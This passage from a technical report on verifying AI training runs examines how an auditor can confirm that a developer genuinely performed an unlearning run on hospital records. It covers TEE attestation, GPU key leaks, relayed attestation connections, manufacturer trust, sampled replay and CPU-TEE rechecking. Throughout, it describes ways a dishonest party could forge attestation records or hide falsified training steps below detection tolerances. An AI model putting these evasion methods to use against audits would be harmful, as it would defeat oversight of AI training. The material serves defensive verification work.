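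GPU memory may also be vulnerable to Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A flipped bit could change a weight without affecting any measurement. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports on GPUThor, an attack on NVIDIA workstation GPUs. GPUThor casts doubt on NVIDIA's earlier advice to use error-correcting memory against such attacks.

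Apparently no one has published a demonstration of GPUThor on the H100 or B200. Those GPUs use stacked memory inside the package, so the result can't be applied to them without a test. An attacker would also need to run the code that causes the flips on the same GPU. In the medical-records case, the GPU accepts work only from the measured virtual machine, so the developer would have to hide that code in the unlearning program, where the auditor could find it.

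### Connections that reach the wrong machine

An auditor sometimes connects directly to a TEE, for example to send secret test questions. The connection normally uses attested TLS, which combines the encryption used by ordinary secure websites with an attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert such a connection to another machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

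The attack works because attestation identifies the software, not the particular machine running it. Two servers running the same image have identical measurements. The auditor might believe it is talking to a server in a guarded data centre while its questions go to a copy of the virtual machine in the developer's office. An interposer there might let the developer read the questions.

Sakurai is less pessimistic about the protocol itself. If the report contains a hash of the server's certificate, as in CENSUS, a relay should succeed only when a private key has leaked. Under Sakurai's assumptions, only a physical attack can leak a key, so the client is safe if the machine is in a secure place. This argument does not help when the developer owns the server, so the auditor first has to establish which machine it has reached and who can open it.

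A saved log has no connection to divert, but the same uncertainty applies because the measurement in the log shows which image ran, and that image could have run on any compatible server.

### Keeping the developer out of the server

For a short run, the simplest way to keep the developer from physically attacking the server is to rent one from a cloud company. The unlearning run takes about 60 GPU-hours in confidential-computing mode, which would cost $240 at $4 per GPU-hour. The developer then has no physical access, and the cloud company has no reason to falsify the result. The hospital has to accept that the records will be on the cloud company's machine, although in protected memory. This arrangement fails if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or if the company would falsify the result for an important customer.

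A developer may refuse to move the weights, or a run may be too large for a rented server. The regulator could then send inspectors to the developer's site:

1. Before the run, the inspectors open the server, check the memory slots and other connections for added devices, and record the identifiers of the CPUs and GPUs.
2. They close the case with tamper-evident seals, set up cameras and block the remote management controller.
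3. The auditor sends a fresh nonce and the run starts.
4. The auditor receives the final chain value and the signed report before anyone removes the seals.
5. The inspectors check the seals and look inside the server again.

The inspectors have to block the management controller because Shen and Qin installed their firmware through it. The auditor has to receive the final value in time. Otherwise, a developer who extracted the key a week later could sign a different log with the same nonce.

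Seals don't help if the developer extracted the key before the inspectors arrived. Sakurai suggests resetting any information that someone could use to forge reports before a machine goes into service, and mentions Intel's SGX Factory Reset. AMD's root seed is in fuses, so a reset can't replace it. The regulator would do better to supply new processors itself, or to buy them through a channel that the developer doesn't control.

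### Tying a report to a guarded machine

Guarding a server is useful only if the auditor can tell that the attestation report came from that server. Every processor with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only processors they know are in secure places. The auditor could do this with a list of the identifiers that the inspectors recorded.

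Sakurai turns such a list into certificates. The organization that guards a machine signs the identifier of its processor, and the auditor checks this signature alongside the usual attestation. A key stolen from another processor fails the check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. A thief could still use a key stolen from the approved processor.

Several other methods exist, and Sakurai compares them:

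| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Limit in the medical-records case |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, which links the signing key to a registered cloud company | In practice for cloud companies only, and only on AMD processors |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The developer is the owner; Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
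| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organizations, by majority vote | Registration requires costly evidence, such as a witness on site |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that issues its own certificates | Depends on how well that organization guards the machine |

Sakurai developed TEE Anchor at the company Acompany, so Sakurai's comparison of it with TPMs isn't neutral. Sakurai counts speed as an advantage, since TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to a check while a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but neither delay matters for a run that takes hours. The auditor should care more about who vouches for the machine. A certificate from the developer would be worthless to the auditor, so the regulator, its inspectors or an independent data centre should issue it.

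These methods identify the CPU but not the GPUs. If the measured software ran on a guarded CPU, it can check the GPUs it uses, and the auditor can compare the GPUs' certificates with the inspectors' list. This would expose a GPU report from a different server.

### Revoking keys

If someone discovers that a key has leaked, the auditor needs to know quickly. Manufacturers can revoke a processor's certificate, but Sakurai notes that someone has to report the problem first and the manufacturer may take time to respond. An organization that issues its own certificates can withdraw one immediately, including when it sells or retires a machine.

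Revocation doesn't help against an attack nobody has noticed. A device that only observes memory traffic leaves no trace in the attestation report, and the developer can remove the device afterwards. The regulator could therefore issue a certificate that expires when the inspectors remove the seals, so that a key leaked later would be useless for new records.

A later leak also casts doubt on older records, because someone with the key could backdate a forged report. The independent log service described earlier can remove this doubt if it published the record's final chain value before the leak. For example, a key that leaked in June can't have been used to forge a record whose final chain value was published in March. But if the only copy of the record was on the developer's disk until June, the auditor can't rule out forgery.

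### Memory encryption that resists replay

A processor could make observed traffic useless by encrypting the same data differently each time. It could keep a counter for each block of memory, raise it with every write, and include it in the encryption. If someone put back an old value, the processor would detect that it didn't match the current counter.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers used counters to change its encryption with every write. Sakurai reports that Intel discontinued it partly because of its effect on performance. According to Chuang and colleagues, server processors switched to simpler encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Counters take up memory, and the processor has to protect them too. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes of counters, and reading a block could require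 several extra memory accesses to check its counter.

Intel offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds a cryptographic check to memory. This can help against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't present it as a defence against devices that only observe traffic, such as the one in TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't replace the memory encryption on existing processors through an update. A full repair would require new hardware, which Sakurai considered unrealistic to wait for in 2026.

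## What rests on the manufacturers

Seals and inspectors can keep the developer out of the server, but the auditor still depends on the companies that made its chips. NVIDIA vouches for the GPUs, and Intel or AMD vouches for the processor that isolates the virtual machine. An auditor who accepts the unlearning log takes five things on their word:

| What the auditor accepts | What a false record would look like | Could the auditor notice? |
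|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use a chip's keys outside the chip | Valid signatures from a chip that did no work or doesn't exist | Only if the chip's identifier is missing from the inspectors' list or appears in two places |
| Signed firmware protects the run | Correct measurements and data hashes, but weights that the host altered | Not until someone finds the flaw |
| Reference measurements are right | Tampered firmware that matches the manifest | Only if other auditors received a different manifest |
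| Revocation data are current | A report signed with a leaked key whose status is still "good" | Only by hearing of the leak elsewhere |
| The verification service answers truthfully | A signed "pass" for a report that should fail | Yes, by checking the report without the service |

### Keys, firmware and reference values

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) assumes that nobody, including the manufacturer, knows a chip's root secret after production, and that nobody can extract it cheaply later. According to Sakurai, the first assumption is already false, because the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. Even a manufacturer that kept no copy of either could certify a new key for a chip that doesn't exist.

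The damage depends on whose key is compromised. Someone who can forge Intel's or AMD's reports can invent the whole log, because the CPU report covers the log's signing key. Someone who can forge only NVIDIA's reports still needs the measured software to write the log, but they could attach a fake GPU that returns weights of their choice. The log would then contain the correct hashes of the program, the data and the new weights, even though the program didn't produce those weights.

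A firmware signature shows who released the firmware, and outsiders can't read most of NVIDIA's code to see what it does. NVIDIA can also lose control of a signing key, as Tyson reports in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. The certificate in that case was for Windows drivers, not attestation reports.

Reference measurements have already been wrong once. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so sound GPUs can fail attestation. An auditor can't tell from the hashes whether a repair or an attack caused the mismatch, and has to accept NVIDIA's explanation. A manifest that allowed a tampered component would be worse, because it would cause no error.

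NVIDIA distributes manifests as files with a SHA-256 hash and the date of the last update, according to the IETF's notes on the service. Auditors could compare their copies to catch a manifest that NVIDIA had altered for one case. The comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that was in every copy.

### Which checks need the manufacturer's servers

An auditor who has trusted copies of the root certificates can check the signatures, the nonce and the hash chain offline on a laptop. Checking the GPU's measurements also requires NVIDIA's manifests, which the auditor can download in advance. Only the revocation check needs a recent response from the manufacturer.

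NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes separate services for manifests, for revocation, and for checking a whole report. An auditor can replace only the report-checking service. Intel's verification service can check a GPU report without sending it to NVIDIA, but Intel says the service still gets the manifests and the certificates' status from NVIDIA. For its own processors, Intel lets other organizations run attestation services on their premises with open-source software.

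Auditors should run the local verifier themselves. According to NVIDIA's instructions, users can supply their own manifests, root certificate and service addresses. This helps an auditor who has saved the right files, but a developer could use the same options to point the program to a false service. Another option runs the program on built-in values when no GPU is present.

For sites without internet access, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates Trust Outpost's network dependence as low but gives the remote service the highest security rating. That ranking may suit a customer worried about outdated data, but not an auditor who doubts NVIDIA. Access to Trust Outpost also requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

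A reply about a certificate's status goes out of date quickly. The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. The auditor should put a nonce in the request. NVIDIA's sample command leaves out the nonce and doesn't check the reply's signature, so the auditor shouldn't copy it unchanged.

If the status service is offline when the unlearning run starts, the software can wait, or record the status as unknown and continue. Continuing does little harm if the auditor can check the status again the next day. Revocation is normally permanent, so a "good" reply after the run shows that NVIDIA hadn't revoked the certificate during the run. The exception is a certificate placed "on hold", which NVIDIA can later reinstate. The local verifier has an option to accept manifests whose certificates are on hold, and the auditor should leave it off.

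Manufacturers also close or change these services:

- On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the service that checked reports from its older SGX attestation scheme. Anyone who had saved a report but not Intel's reply can no longer send it there.
- Older versions of Intel's certificate service were due to close on 30 April 2026, six months later than first planned, according to Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*.
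- NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, and that users would need an account with the company to get one.

A verification program that worked on the day of the run may therefore fail a year later, even though nothing is wrong with the record.

### How long a record stays good evidence

The certificates behind a record expire, even though the record itself has no fixed expiry date. NVIDIA's sample status reply is signed with a key whose certificate is valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. After that, a program that checks certificates against the current date will reject the reply, although it was valid when NVIDIA signed it. The auditor then needs independent proof that the reply existed before the certificate expired.

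The developer should therefore save the log, the reports, the certificates, the manifests, the status replies and the verification program in one bundle, and have the independent log service publish its hash. *TrustMee* (2026) similarly sends a verification program along with the evidence. Unless a trusted authority has signed that program, it can't use the network and must rely on certificates and revocation data attached to the evidence. Such a bundle remains usable after a service closes, but the auditor still has to trust the manufacturer's signatures inside it.

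What later events do to the record depends on whether the developer took these steps:

| Later event | Full bundle, published soon after the run | Record without saved replies or a published hash |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate expires | Still good | Doubtful, because nobody can prove its date |
| The manufacturer closes a service | Still good | The auditor may be unable to finish the check |
| A key leaks after publication | Still good | Someone could have forged it after the leak |
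| The auditor learns that a key leaked before the run | No longer sufficient | No longer sufficient |
| Someone finds a firmware flaw that existed during the run | Depends on whether the developer could have used it | Depends on whether the developer could have used it |

If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate after the run, the verifier can report the reason, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, but the auditor also has to find out when the problem began. Suppose a key leaks in February, the unlearning run happens in March, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate in June. A hash published in March wouldn't rule out forgery, because a forger could already have had the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using a GPU with a revoked certificate and replace it, which protects future work but doesn't establish whether the March record is genuine.

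A record with a full bundle and a published hash can remain good evidence for many years, unless someone discovers an earlier leak or flaw. Without the bundle and hash, the auditor may be unable to complete the check once the certificates expire, which happens within about three years in NVIDIA's example. If a record must last for decades, the auditor should republish the hash under newer signature methods before the old ones can be broken.

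Replay doesn't depend on certificates, but it requires the medical records and the old checkpoints. Once the developer deletes them, the auditor can't use replay if a key turns out to have leaked. The regulator should therefore repeat the revocation check and look for newly reported flaws just before the deletion date.

### Whether a manufacturer would help a developer cheat

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD have little to gain from a false record of one unlearning run, because one developer's dispute with a hospital hardly affects their business. A manufacturer that forged a report could lose the trust of every customer who pays for confidential computing.

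But this argument assumes that someone would catch them. Because the companies publish so little of their designs, outsiders would struggle to discover most of the failures in the first table. The manufacturers also sell to the developers whose records they vouch for. A large developer may buy thousands of GPUs, so NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to delay revoking those GPUs' certificates. If a flaw affected every H100, revoking all their certificates would take a working product away from every customer. Tyson describes a similar dilemma with the leaked certificate, because revoking it might have stopped genuine older drivers from working.

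For a single unlearning claim, delays and mistakes are therefore a bigger worry than deliberate forgery. A regulator can reduce this risk by deciding for itself which firmware to reject instead of waiting for NVIDIA to revoke it. A regulator with jurisdiction over the manufacturer may also be able to demand documents or question the manufacturer's engineers.

All three companies are American, so the United States government might be able to order one of them to sign a false report and keep the order secret. This risk hardly matters to an American or European regulator dealing with a hospital's records, because no government has an obvious reason to intervene. It matters much more when the developer is a government or works for one.

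### Why rival states may not accept the same manufacturer

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how they train AI models, and each has to prove what its data centres ran. If both used American chips, the American government could try to obtain false reports for its own runs. It could also press the manufacturer to revoke the certificates of genuine GPUs in China, so that honest Chinese records would fail the check. If both used Chinese chips, the Chinese government could do the same to the United States.

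Replay has the same problem, because the states would still need computers that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared data centre for re-running parts of each other's work. The states would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had planted a vulnerability. It is unclear what would make them confident, and getting there might take years of joint work. Several layers of ordinary security might also protect the data centre, even if the AI chips themselves aren't secure.

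States that distrust the chip designer have to check that the design contains no back door and that the finished chips match it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers and scanning them. This might not catch a back door in time, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers and nanometre-scale features.

Sampling works well if the manufacturer altered many chips. If 1 percent contain a back door, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But a single CPU with a known key is enough to sign any number of false records. If a state owns 10,000 CPUs and one has such a key, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. Even then, scanning might not reveal it, because a chip whose key the manufacturer copied looks the same as any other.

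### Open firmware and independent evaluation

If NVIDIA published its firmware and made the builds reproducible, auditors could look for flaws and calculate the expected measurements themselves. They would still have to trust the chip to run that firmware and keep its keys secret. Publishing the hardware design would help too, and *Research Directions* suggests that an open design may have fewer bugs than a closed one. The manufacturer could still change the design during production. OpenTitan, a security chip, already has an open-source design, but open processors are far slower than the chips that train large models.

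A manufacturer that won't publish its code could show it to an independent laboratory, as some already do under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists a certificate for NVIDIA software used in vehicles. The evaluation included a search for vulnerabilities at the third of five levels. No comparable certificate seems to exist for confidential-computing mode on the H100 or B200. The auditor would have to trust the laboratory, and a certificate for one firmware version is weak evidence about the next. Evaluating the code also can't rule out that someone copied the device keys at the factory.

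### A second root of trust

The unlearning record already involves two manufacturers, but they vouch for different parts of the machine, so a failure at either can make the record false. If each has a 1 percent chance of having leaked a usable key, independently of the other, the chance that at least one has leaked is about 2 percent. If both had to sign the same facts, a forger would need both keys, and the chance that both had leaked would be 0.01 percent.

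*CCxTrust* (2024) combines a TEE with a TPM to avoid relying on one root of trust. It also describes an earlier design, MATEE, which added a TPM signature because side-channel attacks can expose SGX's signing key. If different companies made the TEE and the TPM, neither could forge the full record alone. But the two signatures are independent only if the TPM measures the software itself. If it only signs what software in the TEE sends it, someone who compromises that software can get both signatures. A TPM also can't observe what happens inside a GPU, so it doesn't provide a second check on NVIDIA.

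### Attestation without a key in the GPU

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, check an A100, a GPU from the generation before Hopper, without using any secret stored in it. A verifier program inside an Intel SGX enclave on the same machine measures how fast the GPU answers:

1. The verifier loads a checking function onto the GPU and sends it a random challenge for each of the GPU's multiprocessors.
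2. The function computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenges.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum and measures how long the GPU takes to answer.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU agree on an encryption key. The function then hashes the user's program and starts it.

The time limit matters because a tampered function could keep a clean copy of the original code and compute the checksum from that, but this takes extra time. The genuine function uses as many of the GPU's registers as it can, so a tampered version that needs more has to keep some values in shared memory. Reading those takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

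SAGE removes the need for NVIDIA's device keys, but the auditor still has to trust Intel's, because the verifier runs in SGX. The WireTap attack extracted this kind of key. Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU's hardware, its driver and NVIDIA's programming software, and assume that nobody physically attacks the chip. The verifier has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed, so a developer who secretly installed a faster GPU could use the time saved to hide tampering. The auditor can't avoid SGX by timing the GPU over the internet, because network delays vary far more than the roughly 500-nanosecond delay between CPU and GPU.

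Ivanov and colleagues suggest that SAGE could complement hardware attestation. In the medical-records case, it could provide a second check if a GPU's key had leaked. Someone would first have to write and tune a new checking function for the H100 or B200 and adapt the method to eight GPUs.

### Purpose-built guarantee hardware

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would check the chip's work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. Its design would be open to inspection, and it would accept updates only if enough of the named parties approved them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says these parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of states, so rivals could share control over the rules.

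In the version that depends least on the GPU's manufacturer, the guarantee processor replaces the GPU's network controller so it can inspect the data passing through. The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the GPU's internal operation. For an unlearning run, the processor could record the batches and updated weights, and recompute some steps or have another trusted machine do so.

Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that would be difficult if the hardware had to be part of the GPU. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older GPUs would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the paper appeared, the change would have been complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting existing GPUs would be faster, but an attacker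 could more easily separate the added part from the GPU.

Someone still has to manufacture the guarantee processor, install its keys and build an enclosure that the developer can't open unnoticed. Rival states could inspect the open design together and choose a factory they both accept. They would then have to check that the finished chips match the design and that nobody kept a copy of the keys.

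## Checking a submitted record and adding sampled re-execution

An auditor who can't rule out a stolen key can replay a few segments of the attested run, which makes a false record much harder to pass off. Replay is one step in a longer procedure that must start before the run.

### The auditor's checklist

In the medical-records case, the regulator or its auditor would work through twelve steps. The description of each step ends with the finding that should stop them from accepting the record.

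1. Agree in writing on the program, its settings, the accepted firmware versions, the replay tolerance, the tests of the finished model and the files the developer must keep. Stop if the developer asks to change the terms after seeing a result.
2. Get the Merkle root of the forget set from the hospital. Stop if the hospital hasn't approved the set or the developer's files give a different root.
3. Read the source code of the virtual-machine image, build the image and calculate the expected measurement. Stop if two builds differ, or if the image can load code or data without hashing them.
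4. Find out who can open the server, and list the identifiers of its CPUs and GPUs. Stop if the developer could open it unsupervised during the run, or could have extracted a key from its processors beforehand.
5. Register the run with an independent log service, choose the seed and send a nonce. Stop if the program is already running, or if the developer can't account for an earlier registered run.
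6. Check the CPU report's signature, certificates, revocation status, firmware version, measurement and nonce. Stop if any of them is wrong or the processor isn't on the list.
7. Check all eight GPU reports, and check that the CPU report covers their hashes. Stop if a report is missing, comes from an unlisted GPU or shows any mode except "on".
8. Recalculate the log's hash chain, check the signature on its last value, and compare that value with the one the log service published. Stop if they differ or the log contains an unexplained restart.
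9. Compare the log with the agreed program, settings, seed and data, and compare the starting weights with the model that customers were using. Stop at any mismatch.
10. Choose some segments and replay them. Stop if the developer can't supply a checkpoint that matches its logged hash, or if the replayed weights differ from the logged ones by more than the tolerance.
11. Test the new weights. Stop if their hash isn't 8d15 or the model still reveals information from the records.
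12. Question the served model through ordinary customer accounts and check the signed hash that comes with each answer. Stop if the auditor can't trace that hash back to 8d15.

The first five steps have to come before the run, and nobody can make up for a missed one afterwards. Reading the source code will probably take the most time.

A failed check doesn't prove fraud. A missing checkpoint is suspicious, but a disk may have failed. The terms should therefore require the developer to keep two copies. If both are gone, the developer should repeat the run.

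### What replay adds to an attested run

Attestation fails if someone steals a signing key, changes protected memory or exploits a flaw in the measured software. These attacks don't affect the auditor's own computers, so if the auditor re-runs a falsified segment there, the weights will differ from those in the log.

Replay fails if the auditor picks the wrong segments, sets the tolerance too loosely, or accepts substitute data that produce almost the same weights. An attested log makes it harder to substitute data in this way.

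If the developer uses a stolen key to sign a log of invented checkpoint hashes, the fraud fails as soon as the auditor asks for one of the files. To have any chance of passing the check, the developer has to produce real files for all the checkpoints.

The developer might therefore run the first ten of the twenty segments honestly and fake the other ten. If the auditor replays three segments at random, the chance that all three are honest is

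> 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 10.5%

If there is also a 5 percent chance that the developer has a usable key, and the two failures are independent, the chance of accepting a false record is

> 0.05 × 0.105 ≈ 0.5%

With attestation alone it would be 5 percent. The three segments make up 15 percent of the run, so replaying them takes about 8 of the 53 GPU-hours estimated earlier.

A developer who cares more about the model's quality than about computing time could run nineteen segments honestly and fake only the last, returning to W₀ with a little noise. Three random picks would miss this 85 percent of the time, so the auditor should always replay the last segment as well. The developer could instead jump back to W₀ in segment 15 and run the remaining five honestly, but the model would then go through a quarter of the unlearning. The auditor should therefore pick late segments more often than early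 ones.

The auditor must not reveal which parts of the run will be replayed before the log is final. The developer may also want proof that the auditor chose them fairly. *ReplayAudit* describes a procedure in which the auditor confirms receipt of the finished log, then waits for the next number from a public randomness service. The hash of that number and the log's last chain value determines which parts to replay. Neither side can predict the result, but the developer must not be able to submit a different log after seeing it. The prototype generated its own random numbers instead of using the public service.

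*ReplayAudit* also tests whether the developer's own figures can help choose which steps to sample. It ranks steps by how sharply the error changed and how far the weights moved, then samples more heavily from the most unusual 15 percent. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, that group contained nine of fifteen steps with a falsified learning rate, but only one of fifteen with a skipped update. On a smaller model, an audit for skipped updates took 38 percent longer with this method than with uniform sampling. Skipping updates is an obvious way to fake unlearning, so the auditor shouldn't rely on such figures when checking an unlearning run.

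The auditor may not need a tolerance. *ReplayAudit* reports exact replays of all 2,100 steps tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. These models are much larger than those Srivastava and colleagues used, but the tests involved fine-tuning small added matrices, and the replay needed the same type of GPU and the same software. Recording the 7-billion-weight runs for exact replay made them take 13 to 50 percent longer than ordinary training, mostly because the GPU had to use slower, repeatable kernels. The same slowdown would add 7 to 26 GPU-hours to the unlearning run. Nobody has shown that exact replay works for a model with 70 billion weights on eight GPUs.

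### When both checks fail together

The figure of 0.5 percent is too low if one problem can defeat both checks:

- The auditor replays the segments in a TEE whose reports the developer can forge. One stolen key is then enough to fake both the log and the result of the replay. The auditor should use its own computers, or at least a TEE from another manufacturer.
- Software on the developer's server chooses the segments. If an interposer exposes its memory, the developer may learn the choice before finishing the log.
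- The false changes are smaller than the tolerance, which is a serious risk in unlearning. Every replayed segment then passes, and only attestation can expose the fraud.
- The agreed program contains a mistake, or the forget set is incomplete. The auditor's replay will repeat the mistake and match perfectly.

A developer skilled enough to extract a key may also know how to exploit a tolerance, so multiplying the two chances probably understates the risk, even if none of these problems applies.

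### Checking ordinary GPUs from a CPU TEE

An A100 or older GPU can't produce an attestation report for the auditor to check. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) combine such GPUs with a CPU TEE that repeats some of the GPUs' work during training. They designed the system for differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model.

Training with differential privacy changes how the program uses gradients. The program computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which is called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the number of examples B:

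> g̃ = (1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

The noise makes the model less accurate, so a developer may be tempted to leave it out and claim otherwise. In the design by Ge and colleagues, the developer controls the GPU but not the noise:

1. The TEE chooses the random seeds and keeps the official copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages. The GPU has its own copy.
2. At each step, the GPU computes and clips the gradients for the current batch and sends their average to the TEE.
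3. The TEE rejects an average longer than C, with a tiny allowance for rounding. An average of vectors no longer than C can't be longer than C itself, so an honest GPU always passes.
4. The TEE decides at random, with probability p, whether to recheck the step. If so, it computes the average again from the same weights and batch.
5. The TEE sends the GPU the seed for that step's noise. Both add the same noise and update their copies of the weights.
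6. After the last step, the TEE finishes any outstanding rechecks and signs a certificate for the final weights.

The TEE randomly chooses whether to recheck a step only after it has received the average, so the developer can't behave honestly on just the steps that the TEE will recheck. The TEE also keeps the noise secret until then, because a developer who knew it in advance could submit an average that cancelled it.

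A CPU takes much longer than a GPU to compute gradients. The TEE therefore rechecks steps in the background while training continues. If any recheck fails, the run gets no certificate.

### Two tolerances and a running total

The CPU and GPU round differently, so their averages never match exactly. Ge and colleagues measure the difference as a share of C:

> z = ‖g(GPU) − g(TEE)‖ / C

On most honest steps z is tiny, but on a few it is about ten times larger. This typically happens when the length of an example's gradient is almost exactly C, because a small rounding difference can then change how much the program shortens it. A single tolerance loose enough to accept these steps would let a dishonest developer push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at every step.

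The TEE therefore uses two tolerances. It first repeats the calculation in 32 bits. If z is below the first tolerance, it accepts the step and adds z to a running total. If z is above that tolerance, the TEE repeats the calculation in 64 bits, which removes most of its own rounding error, and compares again. If the new difference is within the second tolerance, it accepts the step and adds one to a counter; otherwise, it ends the run.

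The run also ends if the running total or the counter exceeds its limit. A developer who stays just below the first tolerance at every step will push the total past its limit, while an honest run will stay under it. For RoBERTa, a small language model, the second tolerance was about 0.012, and the largest difference in honest runs was about 0.008.

Because the TEE rechecks only some steps, the running total includes only some of the differences a developer might hide. Ge and colleagues prove that if the TEE rechecks 10 percent of the steps, a developer has at most a 5 percent chance of hiding differences that add up to more than 5.48 for RoBERTa or 9.50 for GPT-2 over the whole run. In their tests, a total of 1 could steer the model about as far as one completely false step. Within these limits, a dishonest developer could therefore hide the equivalent of roughly five to ten false steps in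 runs of 5,630 to 15,330 steps.

These limits apply only to the hardware and software on which the team measured honest runs, so an auditor would have to measure them again for another type of GPU.

### Overhead

Ge and colleagues tested the system with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, which they treated as untrusted, and an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 virtual CPUs and 512 gigabytes of memory. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

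| Method | Training time compared with the GPU alone |
|---|---|
| GPU, with the TEE rechecking 10 percent of steps | 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer |
| GPU, with the TEE rechecking 15 percent of steps | 11.7 to 30.2 percent longer |
| All training in the CPU TEE | 8.0 to 9.2 times as long |

The team estimated the last row from five training steps per task. The percentages are relative to training with differential privacy, which is usually slower than ordinary training because it needs a separate gradient for each example. The same amount of rechecking could therefore add a larger percentage to an ordinary unlearning run.

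### How much the threshold of 50 steps protects

If the TEE rechecks 10 percent of the steps, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching a developer who falsifies 50 steps, but only a 41 percent chance of catching one who falsifies five. Ge and colleagues therefore have to show that a few false steps do little harm. They set the threshold at 50, which was less than 1 percent of the steps in their language-model runs.

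This number comes from three attacks. In each, the developer secretly trains a second model without noise and uses false gradients to pull the official model towards it. The attacks target the second model's weights from the same step, its closest saved weights, or its final weights. With 50 false steps, the scores improved by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. On two small datasets, the false steps also didn't make it measurably easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

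Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might achieve more with fewer false steps. The harm also depends on the privacy setting. Under strict settings, 120 false steps barely changed an image classifier's accuracy, but under a looser one they raised it from 72 to 85 percent. Rechecking the classifier's training was so slow that the team sampled only 2 or 5 percent of the steps. At 2 percent, the chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps falls to 64 percent.

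The worst case is far worse than these tests suggest. Differential privacy has a parameter ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Ge and colleagues estimate how much M false steps could raise it in a run of T steps on N records:

> ε′/ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

They write that the increase can reach a factor of hundreds, but the formula gives a much larger increase for their own runs. Their smallest language dataset had 18,025 records, and the run on it took 5,630 steps. One false step in that run would raise ε by a factor of about 480, and 50 would raise it by a factor of about 3,400, from 2 to 6,800. At ε = 2, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, while at ε = 6,800 there is effectively no limit.

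A developer could reach this worst case only by repeatedly aiming the false steps at one person's record. Ge and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a more accurate model has no reason to do this. That argument is less reassuring in the medical-records case, because the regulator has to protect particular patients whatever the developer's motives.

### What unlearning would require

The design depends heavily on clipping, which limits how far a false gradient can move the weights. The unlearning program in the example doesn't clip, so if it uses plain gradient descent, a developer could run 999 steps honestly and then at the last step submit one huge gradient that moves the weights back to W₀. Rechecking 10 percent of steps would miss this nine times out of ten. An optimizer such as Adam limits how far each weight can move in one step, so the developer would need more false steps.

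An unlearning version should therefore limit the length of the average gradient, and the TEE should enforce this limit at every step. The developer would have to test whether the program still unlearns well with the limit. The TEE should also always recheck the last few steps. Without added noise, a dishonest developer could steer the weights more precisely, so researchers would have to remeasure the tolerances and their effects.

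The threshold of 50 false steps would also need replacing, since 50 steps are 5 percent of a 1,000-step unlearning run. A new threshold should come from attacks that try to preserve knowledge of the medical records instead of raising accuracy. If ten false steps were enough to preserve it, the TEE would have to recheck about 26 percent of the steps to catch at least one of them with 95 percent probability.

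This is too much work for a CPU. The earlier estimates imply that eight B200s perform about 4.4 quadrillion useful calculations per second and take 24 seconds per unlearning step. If a CPU server performs 5 trillion per second, rechecking one step takes about six hours, and 260 steps take two months. The weights and optimizer state also need 980 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of the virtual machine in the tests.

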